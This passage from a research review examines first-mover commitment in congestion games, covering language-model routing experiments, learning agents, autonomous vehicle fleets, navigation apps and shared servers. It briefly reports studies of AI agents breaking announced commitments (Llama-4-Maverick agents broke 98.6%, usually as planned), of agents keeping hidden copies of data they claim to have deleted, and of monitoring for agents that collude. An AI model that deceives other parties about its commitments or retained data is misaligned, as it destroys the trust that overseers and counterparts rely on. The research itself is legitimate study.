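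Reputation also requires a lasting identity. Hammond and colleagues point out that owners can easily create and delete agents, so they suggest giving agents unique identifiers that others could build reputation systems on. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes a validation registry that keeps a shared blockchain record of checks on agents. The record can show that an agent passed earlier checks, but not that it will behave the same way next time.

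### Traffic outside the commitment

All these methods can fail if the owner controls other traffic. Suppose the company with one unit in the two-link example splits it between two agents and proves only that one of them will keep 1/2 on link 1. Without a commitment, the company would put 2/3 there, so the other agent can send the remaining 1/6 and the outcome doesn't change. To gain from leading, the company has to prove that it will send more than 2/3 on link 1.

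A promise to help can be just as empty. In Pigou's network, a company with 0.4 of the traffic could prove that one of its agents will send 0.2 on the slow link. But the company's best selfish split against a crowd is already 0.2 on each link, so it gives up nothing by keeping the promise.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for shared high-performance computers. Its system checks agents' actions against limits derived from their authorised jobs, and looks for correlations between agents on the same cluster. That might reveal two agents working together on the cluster, but not a partner on a machine outside it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that software agents could keep hidden copies of information they claim to have forgotten. Other agents would have the same reason to doubt a leader that claims to have deleted the password for changing its route.

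### Commitments that hold too well

A commitment that nobody can revoke stays in force even when the network changes. Hammond and colleagues compare inflexible AI commitments with the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could not order one.

Suppose the leader in the two-link example has irrevocably put its whole unit on link 1, and that link then becomes twice as slow. The follower moves all its traffic to link 2, and the social cost is 3.333. If both companies could choose again simultaneously, each would put 1/3 on link 1 and the social cost would be 2.889. The leader could reserve the right to withdraw if the link fails, but the follower would then need a way to check that the failure was real.

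## Do AI agents respond to a first mover as the theory assumes?

The theory assumes that followers choose their best reply to the leader, but AI agents in routing experiments often don't choose their best reply to the other players. Copies of one language model have crowded onto the same road for a hundred rounds, although any one of them could have saved more than an hour by leaving it. Other models, or the same model with a different prompt, come closer to equilibrium. Nobody seems to have tested how such agents respond when one player commits first. However, a theory of followers that learn from experience implies that a patient leader can get its usual advantage even if they don't believe its commitment.

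### Fifty copies of one model on two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 agents commute over two identical roads. The travel time on each road rises linearly from 20 minutes when the road is empty to 100 minutes when it carries everyone. An even split, which gives everyone a 60-minute trip, is both the equilibrium and the planner's choice. Any average above 60 minutes therefore comes from how the agents choose between the roads.

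Each agent was a separate call to the model GPT-5.4 mini. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on each of the last five days, and a daily traffic broadcast. The experiment compared four versions of the broadcast, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

| Broadcast | What the agents did | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost all changed roads every day | 96 |
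| Yesterday's travel time on each road | Swung between the roads less violently | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less-crowded road | Stayed near an even split | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | About 96% stayed on one road | 95 |

The last two broadcasts differ by one sentence. The agents apparently expected the others to follow the tip, so they avoided the road it named. Because they all did this, that road stayed nearly empty, and the next day's broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would take 26 minutes, saving 69. The researchers continued all ten runs to round 100, and none of them left this pattern.

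In one run, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89% of their stated reasons. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its choice, but these are consistent with how the agents behaved.

The pattern depended on the current message. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with yesterday's travel times, nearly all the agents moved to the emptier road the next morning, which moved the jam there. The average fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. With 20 agents who otherwise saw only travel times, warning only five lowered the average from 71 to 65 minutes, because the agents who avoided the emptier road offset those who rushed to it.

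### Other models and more reasoning

The warning affected Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same direction, but much less strongly. It raised their average travel times by about 3 and 5 minutes respectively, and neither model stuck to one road.

When the original model reasoned before answering, the average under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to 70 with low effort and 75 with medium effort. But reasoning did not always help. At its default reasoning setting, the newer GPT-6 Luna settled on one road even when the broadcast contained only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. It never did this without reasoning. All the prompts asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

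Language-model agents can also reach the equilibrium. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which such agents chose between two routes for 20 days and ended up with equal travel times on both.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also paid 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter travel times. Half the groups saw the previous day's travel times, and half saw the tip with the warning. The average travel time was about 62 minutes in both cases, which is what 20 people would average if they chose their routes by tossing coins.

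Some of the people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through the session. But among the GPT agents that saw the warning, 98 out of 100 followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of the rounds.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone saw the tip and the warning.

| Group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
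|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

In the groups with 15 agents, all the agents took the same road in 80% of the rounds. The people learned to take the other road, with the share following the tip rising from 62% early in the session to 95% near the end. They did this without knowing how many agents they faced. When asked afterwards, people guessed that about two-thirds of their group was automated, whatever the true figure.

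These people acted much as the theory expects followers to, adapting to a block of traffic that hardly changed roads. But the agents in that block gained nothing by sticking to their roads. A single controller of all 15 agents could have sent ten down one road and five down the other. The five people would then have done best to take the second road, and everyone's trip would have taken 60 minutes.

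### Why copies are neither a crowd nor one large player

Small users in the theory choose separately, so their mistakes tend to cancel out. Fifty drivers who each toss a coin to choose a route average 60.8 minutes, barely above the minimum. Copies of one model that read the same message make the same mistake, so adding copies does not cancel it out.

The copies also differ from one large player. A company that controlled all 50 cars would split them evenly, but each copy cares only about its own travel time. The copies move together as if one player controlled them, but no one chooses the split that would serve the group.

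A first mover's effect depends on how much traffic the followers withdraw. When the leader adds traffic to one of two shared links, a large follower typically withdraws half that amount from the link, and a crowd that uses both links withdraws the full amount. Copies of an agent that all reach the same conclusion might withdraw all their own traffic or none.

Using copies of the same agent was not enough to cause a jam, since these agents stayed near an even split when they saw only the tip. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jam to the combination of similar agents and a shared message. They did not test groups that mixed different AI models.

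Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested mixed groups of agents, but in a game about access instead of routes. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Each agent used a small language model from the GPT-2, Pythia or OPT families to predict demand, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of trying to use the resource. Diverse agents that adapted by trial and error overloaded the resource more often than simple agents that chose at random when there was room for fewer than about half the group, and less often when there was more room.

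The simple agents have an advantage in this comparison when capacity is scarce. Johnson had each of them try with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, which is already a sensible strategy, while the other agents never learned the capacity. In a similar game, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple baselines.

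### How the agents see the past

A language model has no memory between calls, so each prompt has to describe earlier rounds. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested how much this description matters. They had 18 GPT-4o agents play 40 rounds on each of two networks from an earlier experiment with people.

Each agent saw the history of the game as either a full transcript or a summary. In both formats, the history included either the agent's payoffs or its regret, which is how much better it could have done on another route that round, and either everyone's choices or only its own. The researchers tried all eight combinations.

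On a network with two identical routes, the equilibrium has nine agents on each, at a cost of 300 per agent. The less-used route carried about 40% of the agents on average with summaries, but only about 15% with full transcripts. A steady split of 15% to 85% would raise the cost to 344 per agent.

The other network adds a third route through a shortcut, as in Braess's example. In equilibrium, all 18 agents take the shortcut, at a cost of 360 each. An average of 4.7 agents took it when given a full transcript of payoffs and everyone's choices, compared with 17.7 when each was given a summary of its own choices and regret. People averaged 14.8, and two standard learning algorithms averaged just under 14.

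Total delay on this network can be lower when agents respond badly. A planner would put only two to four agents on the new route, for an average delay of about 298 per agent, and the equilibrium delay is 21% higher. Goodyear and colleagues found that the summaries, which brought the agents closer to equilibrium, generally also lowered their payoffs on this network. Knowing only that AI followers depart from their best replies is therefore not enough to tell whether total delay will be higher or lower than the theory predicts.

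### Agents that learn by trial and error

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In its basic version for routing, an agent keeps an estimate of the travel time on each route. It usually takes the route with the lowest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. After each trip, it moves its estimate for the route it took towards the time it experienced, by a fraction of the difference between them. That fraction, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate.

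Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 Q-learning agents on Braess's network for 100,000 rounds. Everyone's travel time is 2 in equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. When agents learned quickly, their average travel time repeatedly fell suddenly towards the optimum and then rose slowly. These cycles kept the long-run average below 2, and learning rates between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the best results.

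The cycles arise because an agent updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken, so its estimates for the other routes go out of date. When the researchers let agents update their estimates for every route equally fast, the cycles disappeared and travel times rose. The cycles had saved everyone time. When pricing algorithms similarly do better than in equilibrium, economists call it tacit collusion.

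The saving is unlikely to last if each agent's owner sets the learning rate. When all the other agents learn at a rate of 0.6, an owner does best with a rate of about 0.01. An agent that learns this slowly rarely changes its habits while the others adapt to it, so it resembles a player that has committed. But when everyone else learns slowly, a fast learner does better. Carissimo and colleagues found no learning rate that all owners would be content to share. They expect owners to choose different rates, which leaves little or no saving compared with equilibrium.

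Learning speed also affects who bears the delay. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated 200 Q-learners travelling from two origins to one destination. On a version of Braess's network, when all agents learned at the same rate, the total delay was between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither origin had a lasting advantage. When agents from one origin learned faster, they had shorter travel times throughout, but the total delay was about the same.

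The researchers also built a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, in which the equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. With the current lines, the total cost eventually settled at that minimum, even when the two groups learned at different speeds. When they added a hypothetical new line, the total cost stayed above the minimum for some combinations of learning rates.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether learning fast is beneficial because they compare different things. Carissimo and colleagues change one agent out of 100 and let all of them keep exploring, while Michailidis and colleagues change half the population and let exploration fade.

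### What a leader can gain from a follower that learns

A follower's regret over a whole game is how much better it would have done by always choosing the best single action. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other players do.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a leader facing a single follower that is a no-regret learner can get at least its Stackelberg value. That value is the payoff the leader would get from its best commitment if the follower saw the commitment and replied optimally.

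The leader adjusts that commitment slightly, so that the follower has a single best reply and loses at least a fixed amount with any other. It then only has to repeat the adjusted commitment every round. If the follower kept giving other replies in, say, a tenth of the rounds, its regret would grow in proportion to the length of the game. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than that, so the follower must eventually give the best reply in almost every round.

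This removes much of the difficulty with unverifiable commitments. The follower can learn from its own delays, without reading the leader's code, trusting its announcements or even seeing its traffic. But the leader has to wait while the follower learns, and it needs enough rounds afterwards to make the wait worthwhile.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the leader's guarantee of at least its Stackelberg value to followers with private information. This guarantee can fail when there are several followers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learning followers in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg value, and proves a weaker guarantee for any number of followers.

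Deng and colleagues showed that in some games a leader can get more than its Stackelberg value against mean-based learners by changing its behaviour over time. Mean-based learners rarely choose an action that has done much worse than another in the past. Many popular algorithms are mean-based.

The two-link example shows how. Suppose the follower always plays its best reply to the leader's average flow so far, a rule that has vanishing regret in a long game. The leader can put its whole unit on link 1 for the first half of the game and 0.8 of it there for the second half. The average still includes the earlier crowding, so the follower's flow on link 1 rises only from 0.50 to 0.55.

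| Average per round | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1.556 | 0.889 | 2.444 |
| Leader always puts 1 on link 1 | 1.500 | 1.083 | 2.583 |
| Leader puts 1 there, then 0.8 | 1.482 | 1.031 | 2.513 |

The leader gains a little from the follower's slow adjustment. The follower also gains, because the leader eventually uses less of link 1. About half of the extra social cost disappears.

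A follower can prevent this kind of exploitation by using an algorithm with no swap regret, meaning one that could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues proved that the leader then gets no more than its Stackelberg value. The same limit applies to any no-regret follower with only two actions, such as a vehicle choosing between two roads.

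Finding the best plan against a learner can also take too much computation. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) raised the question of whether a fast method exists for mean-based learners. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a plan within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one, even if the leader knows the follower's exact rule and may randomise. The proof uses specially built games, so the problem may still be easy in a small network like the one above.

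These guarantees do not cover the language-model agents that locked onto one road, because their regret did not shrink. A driver that always took the other road would have averaged under 30 minutes instead of 95. The guarantees do not cover the agents without a broadcast either. Almost all of them changed roads every day and averaged 96 minutes, while a single driver that committed to one road would have averaged about 60.

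### Followers that are almost right

If followers make only small errors, the theory needs little change on parallel links. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study small users who accept any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest. They measure how far the social cost can then differ from the cost in exact equilibrium.

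For linear latencies and a small tolerated delay ε, the total cost on general networks changes by at most about √ε in either direction, or about 10% when ε is 1%. On series-parallel networks, which include parallel links, the cost can rise by at most ε and fall by about ε times the number of links on the longest route. That number is one for parallel links, so tolerating a 1% delay on them changes the total cost by at most about 1%.

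When routes are longer, small departures from the fastest route can change travel times more. Suppose ten copies of Pigou's network are joined end to end, and every driver takes the slow link in exactly one of them, with a tenth of the drivers on each slow link. Each driver's route is then only about 1% slower than the fastest one, but everyone's travel time is 9% lower than in equilibrium.

The paper does not model a leader, but once a leader's traffic is fixed, the small users play an ordinary routing game around it. The paper's bounds therefore apply to those users' total delay. They do not cover the leader's delay, or the possibility that the leader would commit differently if it expected the users to respond imprecisely.

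The GPT agents that saw the warning were far outside this range, since their road took almost four times as long as the other. The human groups were not within 1% either. At their typical imbalance, one road took 67 minutes and the other 53. Their total still stayed within about 3% of the optimum because they split almost evenly between the roads, and small imbalances near an even split add little to the total.

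### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have AI agents move after a committed leader in a congestion or capacity game. Leader-follower calculations such as Ghosh and Reddy's assume that followers respond optimally, and the agents in the experiments above choose simultaneously.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this question. In its six games, five agents each plan a move privately, take turns announcing a move publicly, and act after hearing all the announcements. One game is about a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the agents go. The first agent to announce could act as a leader in this game if its announcement were binding, but it is not. Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.6% of their announcements in the bar game, and had usually planned to do so. Honesty varied greatly between games, with Claude Opus 4.6 never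 breaking its word in one and breaking it 62% of the time in another.

When Shi and colleagues mixed different AI models, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as meaningless, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds. Followers could therefore interpret a leader's announcement differently, so an experiment on leadership would have to make the commitment binding and tell the followers that it is.

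The two-road game could test this with only a small change. Software could assign ten of the 50 cars to road A and show this to the other 40 agents before they choose. The possible results differ widely.

| How the 40 followers react | Followers on road A | Leader's average (minutes) | Followers' average (minutes) | Overall average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimally | 15 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
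| Ignore the leader and split evenly | 20 | 68 | 60 | 61.6 |
| All avoid the leader's road | 0 | 36 | 84 | 74.4 |
| All expect the others to avoid it | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In theory, committing to road A neither helps nor harms anyone in this game. If the followers all avoid that road, the leader saves 24 minutes and everyone else loses 24. If each follower expects the others to avoid it, they all take it and the leader is delayed along with them. In experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, the same agents rushed to the emptier road when there was no broadcast and avoided it after a warning, so both reactions are plausible.

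The same agents should also play with the leader's choice hidden, and with an announcement that the leader is free to break. Comparing these versions would separate the effect of commitment from the effect of the message. Another version should use roads of unequal length, because the theory predicts that a selfish leader raises total cost only on such roads. It should include, as followers, one company that controls all the follower traffic, copies of one model that each control a single car, and a mixture of models, since the theory's prediction depends on which of these the leader faces.

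## What follows for vehicle fleets and navigation apps?

In simulations where 30% to 40% of a town's cars are automated and route selfishly, those cars save about 4% of their travel time, other drivers lose 1% or 2%, and the total delay falls slightly. Moving first has little to do with these results, because in most of the studies the fleet responds to the drivers or chooses alongside them. Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to have much effect. Navigation apps reach enough drivers to affect traffic, but they can't make anyone follow their directions.

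### How much traffic a fleet controls today

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day. If all of those rides took place in one city with five million car trips a day, Waymo would account for about 1.4% of the trips. Its rides are spread over several cities, so its share of trips in a city of that size would be lower, though empty cars driving between passengers add some traffic. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, also judge that automated cars in Los Angeles and Beijing are still too few to influence routing significantly. (CAV stands for connected and autonomous vehicle.)

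The earlier bound for unequal players would keep total delay within about 1.4% of the optimum if a single company controlled all the other traffic. But other road users choose their routes independently, and their choices can add far more delay than that even without a fleet. The result for a selfish leader facing independent drivers does carry over. On parallel roads open to everyone, with linear latencies, such a leader doesn't increase total delay, whatever its share of the traffic. A very small fleet can't do harm there even if it tries, because the other drivers change their routes in response.

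A fleet can make up a larger share of the traffic on a particular road, such as an airport exit, than of the city's trips overall. Small groups of vehicles may also gain in ways that latency functions leave out. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) describes three connected cars that arrive sooner by changing routes together, because the traffic signals adapt to them.

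### When drivers cancel out the fleet

Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, studied a fleet that minimises its own total travel time and chooses its routes at the same time as a crowd of drivers. They proved that on parallel roads with convex latencies, under some technical conditions, total delay never rises as the fleet's share of traffic grows. In their example with three roads, total delay stays the same until the fleet has about 25% of the traffic and then falls. Below that share, drivers use every road that the fleet uses, so they offset any change in its routing. Above it, the fleet has a road to itself and keeps some of its cars there to reduce delay for the rest of the fleet, which also helps the other drivers.

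*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a thousand cars crossing a river by one of two routes. The short route takes 5 minutes when empty and 25 minutes with every car on it. The long one takes 15 minutes when empty and about 38 minutes with every car on it. If every driver took the faster route, about 755 would use the short one and every trip would take 16.4 minutes. The table, calculated from the paper's travel-time formulas, shows how much a fleet's aim would matter if the fleet replaced 400 of these drivers.

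| | Fleet cars on the long route | Fleet's average (minutes) | Drivers' average (minutes) | Overall average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet | – | 16.40 | 16.40 | 16.40 |
| Selfish fleet | 263 | 16.36 | 15.85 | 16.06 |
| Benevolent fleet | 400 | 18.75 | 12.20 | 14.82 |

The benevolent fleet reduces the total delay by nearly 10%, but its own trips take 14% longer. The selfish one reduces the total by 2%, and most of that saving goes to the drivers. A benevolent fleet with less than about 24% of the cars would change nothing, and neither would a selfish one with less than about 34%. Whether the fleet or the drivers choose first makes no difference in this example.

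The drivers in the simulation are less precise. Each has a fixed personal preference between the routes, learns only from its own trips, and sometimes picks at random. Too few take the short route for the two travel times to be equal. Every day, the fleet predicts exactly how many drivers will take each route and then chooses, so it moves last. A small selfish fleet sends all its cars down the short route, gaining at the drivers' expense.

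The paper shows most of these effects only in charts, but a steady-state calculation with its settings estimates their size. When the fleet has 10% of the cars, its trips become about 6% shorter than before, the drivers' trips become 1.6% longer, and total delay rises by 0.8%. Jamróz and colleagues found that the drivers gain too once the fleet's share exceeds about 25%. They also found that drivers with weaker personal preferences were harder to exploit. The harm from small fleets therefore comes from the drivers' imprecision, which the fleet can exploit without committing to anything.

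### Fleets in simulated towns

Two studies used a detailed traffic simulator on real street maps. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced 377 of 1,200 drivers with automated cars in a model of Csömör, a town in Hungary. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) replaced 40% of the 1,035 drivers in a model of Ingolstadt, Germany. The table compares travel times after the change with those before it, when all drivers were human and had already learned the roads.

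| Town and share | Aim of the automated cars | Automated cars | Other drivers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csömör, 31% | Selfish | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Csömör, 31% | Reduce everyone's delay | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Csömör, 31% | Increase drivers' delay | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |
| Ingolstadt, 40% | Selfish | −3.7% | +1.7% | −0.5% |
| Ingolstadt, 40% | Selfish, with a small weight on others' delay | −3.8% | +1.1% | −0.9% |

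In the theory, one large player chooses all the routes, but in both towns each automated car learns by trial and error from its own reward. This may explain why the cars in Csömör that tried to reduce everyone's delay increased it. One car's route barely changes everyone's average delay, so the car gets little useful feedback.

Psarou and colleagues gave each car a clearer signal by rerunning the day's traffic without it and counting the difference in everyone else's travel time as the delay it had caused. With a weight of 0.1 on this delay, other drivers lost less and the automated cars did as well as before. Doubling the weight cut the overall saving from 0.9% to about 0.4%, mostly because the automated cars' own trips became longer.

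Automated cars that counted the delay they caused others also had slightly longer trips when most of the fleet ignored that delay. When only the tenth of the automated cars with the most influence on traffic counted it, their trips became 0.2% longer than before the change, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter.

Neither study tests leadership. In Ingolstadt, the drivers never change their habits, so the automated cars adapt to them without facing a response. The drivers' losses might shrink if they could adapt too. In Csömör, the automated cars first learn while the drivers' habits stay fixed, and then both sides learn together. Both studies come from the same group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, which produced most of the other fleet simulations discussed here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

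Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) warn in their position paper, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, that simulation alone cannot settle such questions, because there is no accurate model of how people choose routes. Training the cars in real traffic instead could destabilise it, since drivers would adapt unpredictably.

### Trips that share only some roads

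Drivers can usually use the same roads as a fleet, but they start and finish in different places, so some have alternatives that others lack. This has a similar effect to private links. *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks* (Battifarano and Qian, 2023) gives an example in which a selfish fleet raises total delay even though it chooses at the same time as everyone else.

Their network has two roads, each with local traffic that has no other route, and one unit of through traffic that can take either. The fast road has latency 10x and 2.75 units of local traffic, and the slow one has latency x + 50 and 13 units. Without a fleet, all the through traffic takes the fast road, which also minimizes total travel time. If a fleet controls all the local traffic on the fast road, one unit of the local traffic on the slow road, and 0.05 of the through traffic, it sends its through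 traffic along the slow road to shorten the trips of its many cars on the fast one. The fleet's total travel time falls by 0.05 and everyone else's rises by 0.125, so the overall total rises by 0.008%.

The fleet would do the same if it moved first. The fast road takes 37 minutes and the slow one 63, so the other through drivers would not switch roads. Battifarano and Qian call the example contrived and leave open whether the effect occurs in real networks.

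They also calculated how large a fleet would have to be to bring the total delay down to the planner's level. On parallel roads, a selfish fleet can do this only if it controls all the traffic, unless the drivers already reach the optimum without it. A smaller share of the traffic is enough on real street networks.

| | Sioux Falls | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the model | 76 | 5,449 |
| Share needed by a selfish fleet | 33% | At most 83% |
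| Share needed by a benevolent fleet | 14% | 31% |
| Fall in total travel time | 3.8% | 1.2% |

The selfish fleet needs a larger share of the traffic than the benevolent fleet, but it benefits from the change. In Sioux Falls, its travel time falls by 4.3%, while the benevolent fleet's rises by 3.4%. The 4.3% comes from a simpler calculation in which the selfish fleet has 37% of the traffic. In Pittsburgh, both fleets save time, though the benevolent one saves only 0.2%.

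These shares assume that the fleet serves exactly the right trips. In the selfish solutions, about 95% of the origin–destination pairs in Sioux Falls and 85% in Pittsburgh belong entirely to the fleet or entirely to ordinary drivers. A company whose customers are spread evenly across the city might need many more cars. With a different set of trips, a selfish fleet could make up 79% of the traffic in Sioux Falls and leave the load on every road unchanged. A regulator therefore can't judge a fleet's effect from its share of traffic alone.

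### Can a fleet act as a leader?

A fleet that can reroute its cars every few minutes has not committed to today's split. Drivers also can't easily see that split, since a fleet car may look like any other. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* develops a way to infer a fleet's flows from the total traffic on each road, but drivers may not need this information. They learn from their own travel times, so a fleet that keeps a similar pattern for months could in effect become the leader, as with the learning followers in the previous section. On shared parallel roads, the fleet would still gain nothing against drivers who learn to take the fastest route.

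A fleet might gain more by committing to randomize its routing. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) models a fleet operator that wants as many customers as possible. Each day, drivers can choose their own route or hand their car over to the fleet. The operator moves first by committing to a lottery over routing plans, and drivers don't learn the day's result before they leave.

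Suppose 200 cars use two identical roads, each of which takes 5 minutes when empty and 10 minutes with 100 cars on it, following the travel-time formula in the group's 2026 paper. A fleet of 120 cars puts 90 on one road and 30 on the other, and chooses at random each morning which road gets the 90. The other 80 drivers can't tell which road will be crowded, so they split evenly. One road then takes 13.45 minutes and the other 7.45. The independent drivers average 10.45 minutes, and the overall average is 11.35, which is 13.5% more than the 10 minutes it would be if all 200 cars split evenly.

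The fleet's own cars average 11.95 minutes, but the lottery can still win it customers. Someone who enjoys not driving might count each minute in an automated car as 0.7 of a minute at the wheel. Even the slow road would then feel like 9.4 minutes, so this customer would stay. Someone who dislikes automated cars might count each minute as 1.3. The fleet can keep this customer by reserving them a place on the fast road, where the trip would feel like 9.7 minutes. With an even split, the trip would feel like 13 minutes and the customer would leave.

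This strategy depends on keeping each day's routing secret. If the 80 independent drivers could see from live traffic information which road the fleet had filled, 70 of them could take the other one. Both roads would then carry 100 cars, and the extra delay would disappear. A larger fleet could still keep traffic uneven if too few independent drivers were left to balance it.

In their 2026 simulations, Jamróz and colleagues also let fleets make false promises about average travel times. Drivers gradually lost trust in a fleet that missed its promises, but fleets with randomised routing still gained a lasting advantage by promising half the lowest possible average time. A fleet that split its cars in the planner's proportions gained only temporarily from overpromising. Randomised routing won more customers when there was one fleet, but the results were mixed when two competed. The researchers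 propose rewarding operators partly for lower travel times across the whole system, so that operators gain less from such strategies.

### Navigation apps

Navigation apps influence far more traffic than robotaxis do. Battifarano and Qian use surveys and market data published between 2016 and 2021 to estimate that about 66% of US drivers used a smartphone navigation app and 55% used one owned by Google. They also cite an estimate that ride-hailing made up at most 14% of vehicle miles in the largest US urban areas. Google's nominal share is more than a selfish fleet would need in Sioux Falls, though less than the upper limit for Pittsburgh. But people who use an app don't use it on every trip, and the app may suggest the route they would have taken anyway.

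When an app shows each driver the fastest route, its users behave like the theory's small users, only better informed. The app becomes a large player only if it sends some users on slower routes to save time for the others. Battifarano and Qian suggest that a company with many users would have a reason to do this, because it could offer them a lower average travel time than its competitors.

Such an app's plan can fail because users can refuse the routes it gives them. Suppose 40% of the drivers in Pigou's network use the app. It sends half of them on the slow link, where the delay is 1, as a selfish company with that share would. The delay on the fast link falls from 1 to 0.8, so the users' average delay is 0.9. But anyone told to take the slow link can save almost 0.2 by ignoring the advice. If half of them do, the users' average rises to 0.925, and if all of them do, everyone's delay returns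 to 1.

Taking turns would give each user an average delay of 0.9, but people without the app would still have a delay of 0.8 every day. The app therefore has to offer something else, such as convenience, or rely on users not noticing. Battifarano and Qian point out that users would find it hard to check whether a suggested route was the fastest, and that many already accept routes that Google Maps labels as slower but better for the environment.

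An app's advice is also a weak commitment because the app keeps revising it. Its directions change the traffic it forecasts, so the forecast is accurate only if it accounts for them. When the forecast and the directions agree, the app and the other drivers are responding to each other, which is much closer to simultaneous choice than to leadership.

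## What follows for shared computing and for markets?

A selfish first mover can raise total delay more on a busy server than on links with linear latencies, because delay climbs steeply near capacity. The provider's rules on priority, refusals and prices can remove this harm, though some rules would make an early claim permanent. In a market where sellers choose quantities, committing first usually lowers the sellers' joint profit but benefits buyers. Where sellers choose prices, it tends to raise those prices, which hurts buyers.

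### A server near capacity

Suppose two companies' AI agents send jobs to one server. Jobs arrive at random times, take random lengths of time to run, and wait their turn. If the average job takes 1 unit of time on an empty server, the standard queueing model gives an average delay of 1/(1 − X), where X is the load as a share of capacity. The delay is 2 units at half load, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Each company can also use a slower service that always takes 5 units.

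The leader has 0.522 units of work and the follower has 0.315.

| | Leader on server | Follower on server | Load | Average delay on server | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.630 | 2.70 | 1.886 | 0.851 | 2.737 |
| Leader commits first | 0.522 | 0.169 | 0.691 | 3.23 | 1.688 | 1.277 | 2.965 |
| Leader's jobs have priority | 0.522 | 0.031 | 0.553 | 2.24 | 1.092 | 1.565 | 2.657 |

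Commitment raises the social cost by 8.3%, compared with 5.7% in the two-link example. The leader's cost falls by about 10% and the follower's rises by 50%.

The follower withdraws about 71% of what the leader adds, compared with half on a linear link. A higher load also makes the delay curve steeper, so each job the follower keeps on the server slows its other jobs more. The load therefore rises only from 63% to 69%, but this raises the delay by 20%. At the higher load, one more unit of work on the server would add about 10.5 to the total delay, mostly by slowing other jobs, while running it on the slow service would add 5.

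The effect is larger when the alternative is slower, because both companies then run the server closer to capacity. Suppose the slow service takes 20, the leader has 0.727 units of work and the follower has 0.414. Commitment raises the server's load from 83% to 88%, its delay from 5.8 to 8.6, and the social cost by 15%. Going first still changes nothing against a large enough crowd of small users, as on other shared links.

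Real servers differ from this model in ways that can make overload worse. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) describes a planning tool for fleets of graphics processors and warns that queueing gets especially bad when a few requests are very long. Language-model servers also process requests in batches. Novotny, Szeto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cap-and-Track* that extra requests raise a server's output only up to a point, after which they just add delay. When the researchers replayed traffic on a real server with no limit on admissions, the server stayed busy but eventually completed no requests within their time limits.

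### Who waits, and who pays

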